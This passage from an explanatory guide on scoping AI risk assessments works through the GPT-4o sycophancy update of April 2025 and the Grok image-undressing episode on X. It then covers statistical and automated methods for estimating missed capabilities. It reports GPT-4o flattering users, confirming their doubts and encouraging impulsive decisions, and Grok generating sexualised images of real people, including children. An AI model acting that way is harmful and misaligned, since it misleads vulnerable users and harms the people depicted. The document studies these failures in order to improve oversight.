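| Someone listed it, but nobody tested it | The organisation knew about it but had no test for it before release | Write a test and require it before release |
| Someone tested it, but others overruled the result | A test or a tester raised a concern, and the release went ahead | Change who can stop a release, and on what evidence |

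Only the first explanation is a failure of scoping. A longer inventory wouldn't have helped an organisation that ignored its own testers. An organisation can also list a risk and underestimate it, as Boeing did with MCAS. More than one explanation can apply to the same case, and outsiders often can't tell them apart without internal records.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. As well as flattering users, it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger people's mental health or lead to risky behaviour. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

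OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and could see a problem by Sunday the 27th. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the causes in unusual detail. OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding answers that score well on several measures, such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a reward based on whether users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this probably encouraged flattery. OpenAI thinks the combined changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when assessed on its own, so the separate assessments also missed how the changes interacted.

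Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Experts held long conversations with the model, and safety tests mainly covered harm that a malicious user could cause. A small group of users also tried the model in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. The automated results were generally good, and the users seemed to like the new version.

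OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so not having identified the risk is a poor explanation for this failure. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Researchers at the company were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model.

The second explanation fits much better. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its pre-release checks, and the research on emotional reliance wasn't yet part of that process. Nobody had explicitly asked the expert testers to look for sycophancy either. The safety tests couldn't fill this gap because they focused on malicious users, while sycophancy could harm an ordinary user asking for advice.

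Some evidence also supports the third explanation. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, and others were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI considered holding back the update but gave more weight to the positive A/B test results, a decision it later called wrong. The testers' warning was vague because they had not measured sycophancy, but taking it more seriously might have prevented the release even without a new test.

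Scoping played a smaller part. OpenAI admits that it hadn't focused on how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. The company knew about the tendency toward sycophancy, but its understanding of who this might hurt was out of date. Reopening the assessment when users began relying on the system in a new way could have given the missing sycophancy test a higher priority.

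OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when A/B results are good. The account comes from OpenAI, which chose what to disclose, but it is more credible where it makes unflattering admissions, including the decision to override its testers.

### Grok's image functions on X

At the end of 2025, users of the social media platform X began asking its built-in AI chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports that the surge began on 31 December, after X's owner, Elon Musk, shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. X didn't restrict the function until 8 January. The Decoder cites an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Some images showed children.

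British and European regulators opened investigations that month, and both asked whether X had assessed the risks before making the functions available. Ofcom, the British regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) lists the duties at issue. X must assess the risk that people in the UK will see illegal content and the risk its service poses to children. It must update both assessments before making any significant change to the service. Other duties concern preventing and removing illegal content, protecting privacy and checking ages. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

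The European Commission's case falls under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as the spread of illegal content. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying that a platform must also carry out a separate assessment and send it a report before deploying a function with a critical impact on the platform's risk profile. The Commission is investigating whether X did this for Grok.

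Britain's "significant changes" and the EU's "critical impact" tests have the same weakness. A company must already have some idea of how dangerous a new function is to know whether it needs an assessment. A team that regards an image editor as a minor addition might never assess it. The retailer can avoid this problem by reopening its scope for every new tool, however harmless the tool appears. That rule would be more burdensome for a platform that changes its service every week, but even a short written check of each change would record what the team considered.

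X's reports under the EU's Digital Services Act are the best public evidence of a scoping failure. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of the three annual reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk, although Grok was integrated into the platform. She concluded from the legal and technical connections between the two that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, so it belonged in the assessment. She calls the omission a scoping problem, because allowing it would let platforms decide arbitrarily which services to include.

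According to Vergnolle, one of X's reports called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated the risk of its spread as low, citing X's existing controls. X had therefore listed the harm but not the chatbot's ability to generate images on request, which could cause it. X's controls may have been adequate for images that users uploaded, but the report gave no reason to think they would also work for new images made by the chatbot.

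X's 2026 report acknowledged that AI features make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but it referred mostly to images made outside the platform, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). An assessor who assumes that AI images come from outside will look for ways to detect them when they are uploaded, and may pay little attention to limiting what the platform's own chatbot can produce.

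Outside auditors also check these reports, but Scott and Jahangir found that many auditors declined to judge areas that regulators were already investigating, because they couldn't get all the relevant information. An omission could therefore stay unassessed for as long as the investigation lasts.

A published report is weaker evidence than a company's internal records. X may have assessed Grok privately and left the results out, in which case the first explanation would be wrong. Vergnolle's article is also an opinion piece summarising a forthcoming study. She argues that Grok's safeguards were removed or never built in pursuit of speed, edginess and market value. If so, people at the companies may have known what Grok could do and accepted the risk rather than overlooked it. She also cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small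 might have listed the danger but lacked the time to test for it.

Neither regulator has settled the question yet. In October 2026, Ofcom (2026) reported that it had gathered extensive evidence, including on how X assessed the risk of illegal content, and would now decide whether X had complied. If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to believe that X failed in its duties, it will issue a provisional view, and X can respond before the final decision. The Commission's investigation was still open in early December. The Commission had fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for other matters, including deceptive design and a lack of transparency about advertising.

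During the investigations, Ofcom found that some users who hadn't verified their age could still see pornography on X, and the company fixed this. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International) reports that Ofcom will therefore concentrate on illegal content and complaints for the rest of the investigation. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, has also stopped people in the UK from using the separate Grok chatbot to view, make or share pornography, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026).

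A company that assesses only the products a law covers could leave out the same capability in its other products. Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) explains that the Online Safety Act treats an AI-generated image shared on a social network like any other post. But the Act doesn't cover a chatbot that lets people talk only to the chatbot itself, doesn't search several websites or databases, and can't generate pornography. One model could therefore fall under the Act in one product and outside it in another.

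Ofcom is also applying the duty to assess changes before launch in cases unrelated to chatbots. In November 2026, Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom Investigation Puts Pre-launch Risk Assessments In The Spotlight* (2026) described a new investigation into a feature that makes shared content disappear after someone views it. Ofcom is asking whether the platform properly assessed the risks before introducing the feature, and hasn't found a breach.

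An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people in pictures took effect in December 2026. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs new rules when it could enforce the existing ones more vigorously. The existing duty to assess risks can cover a function that lawmakers never imagined, but only if the company includes it in its assessment. A ban applies even to functions the company left out, though lawmakers must have named them.

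## Checking the list and deciding when to stop

An assessor can estimate how much an inventory is missing by having two people search independently and comparing the operations they find. An estimate is necessary because there is no complete list of what the system can do. If the two people find nearly the same operations, they have probably missed few, and the less their findings overlap, the more they have probably missed.

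### Comparing two lists

Suppose two assessors, Ana and Ben, list the refund agent's operations without seeing each other's work. Ana finds 20 and Ben finds 18, and 15 operations are on both lists. Together they have found 20 + 18 − 15 = 23 different operations.

Ana found 15 of Ben's 18 operations, or 83 per cent. If she found the same share of all the operations, then her 20 are 83 per cent of the total, which must be 24. The general formula, for lists of *n*₁ and *n*₂ items with *m* in common, is

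*N = n₁ × n₂ / m*

Here it gives 20 × 18 / 15 = 24, so the assessors have probably missed one operation.

Biologists use this formula, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, to count wild animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then see how many animals in a second catch already have marks. Software engineers have used the same method, called capture-recapture, since the 1970s to estimate how many defects remain in a program or document.

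Chance matters a great deal with such small numbers. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, recommend a version by Chapman that corrects for small samples:

*N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1*

For the refund agent, this gives almost the same answer, 23.9. It also works when the lists have no items in common, whereas the simpler formula would divide by zero. In *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002) prefer a range to a single figure. The usual 95 per cent range for Ana and Ben's lists extends to about 26, so they could easily have missed three operations by chance alone.

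Both assessors also need to count the same way. If Ana writes "changes a delivery address" and Ben writes "redirects a parcel", they may mean the same operation. Someone has to match the entries before counting the overlap, or the overlap will look too small and the estimate will be too high.

### Why the estimate is usually too low

The formula assumes that every operation is equally easy to find. In practice, both assessors will notice refunds, and both may overlook an operation that the documentation barely mentions.

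Suppose the agent has 30 operations, 20 obvious and 10 obscure. Each assessor has a 90 per cent chance of finding each obvious one and a 10 per cent chance of finding each obscure one. On average, each finds 19 operations, and 16.3 of these are on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 22, and the two lists together contain almost 22, so the search looks finished even though the assessors have missed more than eight operations, nearly all of them obscure.

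Evidence from software inspection shows how large this error can be. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used data from professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center who had searched eight requirements documents for defects. The researchers knew how many defects each document contained, between 15 and 29, so they could check the estimates. They combined the inspectors' results for every possible team of a given size and applied several formulas.

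The Lincoln–Petersen estimate was typically 45 per cent too low with two inspectors and 34 per cent too low with three. For teams of fewer than four, no formula met the researchers' standard of a typical error within 20 per cent and no wild overestimates. For four or more experienced inspectors, Briand and colleagues recommend a "jackknife" formula, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

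Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimates, and proposed correcting its estimates with a factor based on experience. Briand and colleagues tested a simple correction, scaling each estimate up by the typical error on other documents. With two inspectors, the results became much more erratic, and estimates that had been nearly right became too high. The retailer therefore shouldn't divide its 24 by 0.55 and conclude that the agent has 44 operations.

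An inaccurate estimate can still lead to the right decision. El-Emam and Laitenberger give the example of a document with 30 defects, of which inspectors find 20, or 67 per cent. An estimate that is 20 per cent too low puts the total at 24, which makes the inspection look 83 per cent complete. An organisation with a target of 57 per cent would still be right to accept the inspection, but one with a target of 70 per cent would wrongly stop inspecting.

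An estimate that many operations are missing is therefore more useful than an estimate that few are. If Ana and Ben had only 9 operations in common, they would have found 29 in total, and the formula would estimate that 40 exist. Even a rough estimate of 11 missing operations is a good reason to keep looking, but an estimate of one missing is only weak evidence that the search is nearly complete.

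The retailer could reduce shared blind spots by giving the assessors different starting points. Ana could start from the tools' documentation while Ben works backward from possible thefts. Their combined list would probably be longer, but the estimate would be less reliable, because people who look for different things find fewer of the same items and the formula then gives too high a total. The longer list is worth more than an accurate estimate, and an overestimate only leads to extra searching.

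More assessors would help with the estimate but might add little to the list. El-Emam and Laitenberger cite an experiment in which two inspectors found nearly as many defects as four, and both teams did better than one person. For a single agent, two assessors are a sensible minimum, with more for systems that could do serious harm.

A retailer with only one assessor can use an older method, which Mills proposed for software in 1972. An engineer adds five harmless operations to a test copy of the agent without telling the assessor. If the assessor finds only three, they have probably missed real operations too. Finding all five is weaker evidence that they found all the real ones, because planted defects tend to be easier to find than real defects, according to critics cited by Briand and colleagues.

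### Estimating what the logs have not shown

Usage logs allow a different estimate. Suppose an engineer searches 15,000 sessions and finds three operations that each appear in exactly one session. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next session will include an operation nobody has seen before:

*number of operations seen exactly once / number of sessions = 3 / 15,000 = 1 / 5,000*

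Only three of the 15,000 sessions in the log contain something that no other session does. The next session is about as likely to contain something new as a randomly chosen logged session is to contain something the others don't, so the chance is about 1 in 5,000.

This estimate doesn't require knowing what is missing, whereas the formula for sampling logs needs the rate of a particular function. If the agent handles 10,000 sessions a day, about two will involve an operation that isn't yet on a list drawn from the log. But the estimate doesn't show how many such operations there are. There might be one that occurs in 1 session in 5,000, or ten that each occur in 1 in 50,000. Because the estimate is based on only three operations, the true rate could easily be twice as high.

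The Good–Turing estimate can't cover functions that no one triggers. Suppose the refund agent can read incoming messages through its mail account, but no customer's request ever leads it to do so. This function will never be among the operations seen once, however long the log grows. As customers repeat familiar requests, the estimate will fall towards zero, even though the agent can still read incoming messages.

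The estimate also assumes that future sessions will be like past ones, but a thief's sessions won't be. A low figure therefore means that ordinary customers are unlikely to reveal anything new. To find functions that nobody uses, the retailer still has to compare the agent's permissions with its logs. Ana and Ben can also list such functions, because they read documentation as well as logs.

### What automated tools add

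Language models can help with the search. GovTech's ARCvisor is the closest to what a retailer needs. It uses a form that the user fills in, or the system's public code, to pick out the ARC categories that seem to apply, and it suggests scores for each risk.

In the pilot where ARCvisor's accuracy was rated 4.4 out of 5, all participants said it more than halved the time they needed. Foo and colleagues describe the sample as small but don't give its size, so the one missed capability that a participant reported could be one in a handful of systems or one in dozens. They measured coverage by asking whether the tool had found all the "intuitively obvious" risks, but participants who had forgotten a function themselves might not have noticed that the tool had missed it too.

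ARCvisor can choose only from the ARC list, and its choices depend on the material it is given. If the retailer's form doesn't mention password resets, the model is unlikely to tick System Management. The agent's code might show the resets, but it may not show everything the database account is allowed to do.

Other researchers have models search for capabilities without a fixed list. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, use one model as a "scientist" to investigate another, the "subject":

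1. The scientist looks at a sample of earlier tasks and invents a new kind, including instructions and a way of scoring the answers.
2. It compares the proposal with the most similar earlier tasks and discards it if it isn't interestingly different.
3. The subject attempts the task several times.
4. The system records a capability if the subject consistently succeeds, or a failure if it consistently fails.

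With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, for about 10 cents per task. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but made a mistake in three steps of simple arithmetic. A person writing tests might not have expected that combination.

The search was far from complete, since about 20 per cent of proposals still counted as new at the end. Judging by the refund agent's log, only 0.02 per cent of its sessions involve something new. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a model can keep inventing variations on a task indefinitely, and a new task isn't necessarily a new capability.

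Lu and colleagues found that repeated runs with GPT-4o as scientist produced similar collections of tasks. When they used Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scientist instead, it found 2,873 tasks in 46 groups, many of them unlike GPT-4o's. The similarity between the GPT-4o runs therefore didn't show that their lists were complete. The runs had missed some of the same tasks, as two assessors with the same training might. Lu and colleagues suggest using several scientist models together.

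Human reviewers judged 92.2 per cent of the GPT-4o tasks clear and valid. The automated scoring agreed with human judgements fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.86 (which combines how many correct answers the scorer recognised with how often it was right to call an answer correct). But people judged 21.5 per cent of the answers wrong, and the scorer accepted about four-fifths of those. This is the safer kind of error for an inventory, because it adds capabilities that a person can later remove, but it would be a serious problem for anyone relying on the method to find a model's failures.

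The experiments covered only single written replies from models that are now old, so they show little about what an agent can do with tools. Lu and colleagues recommend the method as an addition to existing tests. Researchers are still using the approach. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026), for example, prompts a scientist model to invent varied tasks that might reveal surprising capabilities or failures.

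Trying every task on every capability soon becomes expensive. In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025) propose Active Learning for Capability Evaluation, a method for choosing what to test next. They had a model divide mathematics into 10 areas and 78 capabilities, then write 8,529 tasks. Their method places similar capabilities close together on a map and uses the scores measured so far to predict the rest. It then tests whichever capability would most reduce uncertainty across the whole map.

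In a trial with OpenAI's o3-mini, the predictions improved as the method tested more capabilities. The researchers also checked 180 tasks by hand and agreed with the automated verifier on 91.7 per cent of them. Most of the verifier's errors were harmless, since it rejected 14 sound tasks and accepted only one that was faulty. However, many tasks for the same capability were too similar, and a single model wrote and verified all the tasks.

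The method selects capabilities to test from a list fixed in advance, so it can't yet show that the list is too short. Afkanpour and colleagues plan to let it generate new capabilities during the search. The method also assumes that a model performs similarly on related capabilities. This is often reasonable, but it could cause the method to miss a dangerous skill when the model is poor at related ones. Mathematics is also unusually easy to divide into topics and score.

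The retailer could use the idea of a scientist model on a smaller scale. It could have a model invent thousands of unusual requests, send them to an isolated test copy of the refund agent, and record which operations they trigger. This might reveal functions that no customer has used, which the Good–Turing estimate can't do.

### What a wide scope costs

A wide search takes time. At ten minutes each, scoring the refund agent's 42 risks would take seven hours. An organisation with 200 similar agents would need 1,400 hours, and more whenever the systems changed. Foo and colleagues built ARCvisor partly because manual assessments are slow, prone to error and hard to keep up to date.

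A long list can also divert attention from the risks that matter most. An assessor with 42 entries to complete by Friday may spend as long on overloaded systems as on stolen accounts. This is a reasonable worry because the form gives every entry the same amount of space, though there is little evidence on how often it happens in AI assessments.

Box-ticking may be the most harmful drawback, because it produces an assessment that looks complete. A team that has to explain why 30 risks don't matter will be tempted to copy the same sentence 30 times. ARCvisor prompts users to review each of the model's suggestions, but accepting a box that is already ticked is easier than questioning it.

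Teams may also skip checks. El-Emam and Laitenberger describe a survey at Hewlett-Packard in which more than half of respondents had never reinspected anything. At AT&T, engineers sometimes didn't reinspect software even when their own data indicated that they should. An organisation that asks for a second list of capabilities therefore needs someone with the authority to reject an inventory that lacks one.

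### Listing widely and varying the depth

Most of this effort goes into assessing capabilities in depth. Listing them takes much less, so the argument for short lists in developers' safety frameworks doesn't apply to an inventory. A retailer can list many capabilities and assess only some in depth.

Khoo and colleagues show how this works with Researcher, their hypothetical research assistant, which clarifies a user's question, plans the research, searches the web and writes a report. They count 38 applicable risks, which the team scores for impact and likelihood. Only 10 reach the company's relevance threshold, and these give the team 17 controls to adopt or adapt. The other 28 risks need only two scores and an explanation.

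The figure of 38 is probably too high, as the total for Vibe Coder was. The draft register lists only 28 for Researcher. The example still shows that an organisation can consider many risks briefly and act on a few. It can also adjust the amount of work by changing its threshold, without shortening the list.

The refund agent's functions could receive three levels of attention.

| Level of attention | What the team does | Example |
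|---|---|---|
| Brief | Records the tool, its limits and the reason for low scores | Filing tickets that employees read |
| Standard | Also chooses controls and checks that they work | Sending emails about refunds |
| Thorough | Also has testers try to misuse the function, alone and with others | Resetting passwords |

A quick, mistaken score could leave a serious risk with only brief attention, so someone other than the original assessor should rescore a few of the risks the team set aside, starting with those that would do the most damage. This might take an hour, and it makes copied explanations easier to spot.

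The same approach helps decide when to stop searching. The estimates count operations without considering how much harm each could do, but missing password resets would matter far more than missing an operation that checks stock levels. Before stopping, the retailer should account for every operation that its permissions allow. A third person could then spend an afternoon looking only for ways to move money, change accounts or contact customers. If that search finds nothing that would need a control, the retailer can reasonably stop until something in the boundary statement changes.

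### Signs that an inventory is too narrow

A reviewer who didn't build the system can still notice that its inventory is probably incomplete.

| Sign | What the reviewer should check |
|---|---|
| Every entry matches the product description | What else the same tools could do |
| Entries name whole tools, such as "email" | Each operation in the tool's documentation |
| Some categories are blank | Whether anyone considered them, and why they don't apply |
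| Every listed operation appears in recent logs | Permissions that nobody has used |
| Every risk comes from the register | Harms specific to this system |
| Many low scores have the same explanation | A few of those scores, worked out again |
| Two assessors' lists are almost identical | Whether they shared notes or used the same document |
| The inventory is older than the newest tool | What has changed since its date |

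Each sign can have an innocent explanation. A simple agent may do only what is in its product description, and two careful assessors may agree because they have found everything. Finding an operation that the system can perform but that isn't in the inventory is much stronger evidence.

The reviewer can look for omissions by choosing ten permitted operations at random and checking whether each is in the inventory. If a fifth of permitted operations are missing, the sample has about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only one of 24 is missing, the chance is about 42 per cent, so finding no omissions doesn't rule out a small gap. The reviewer should therefore also check a few operations chosen for the damage they could do. For the refund agent, the permission to change customers' login details should be among the first.
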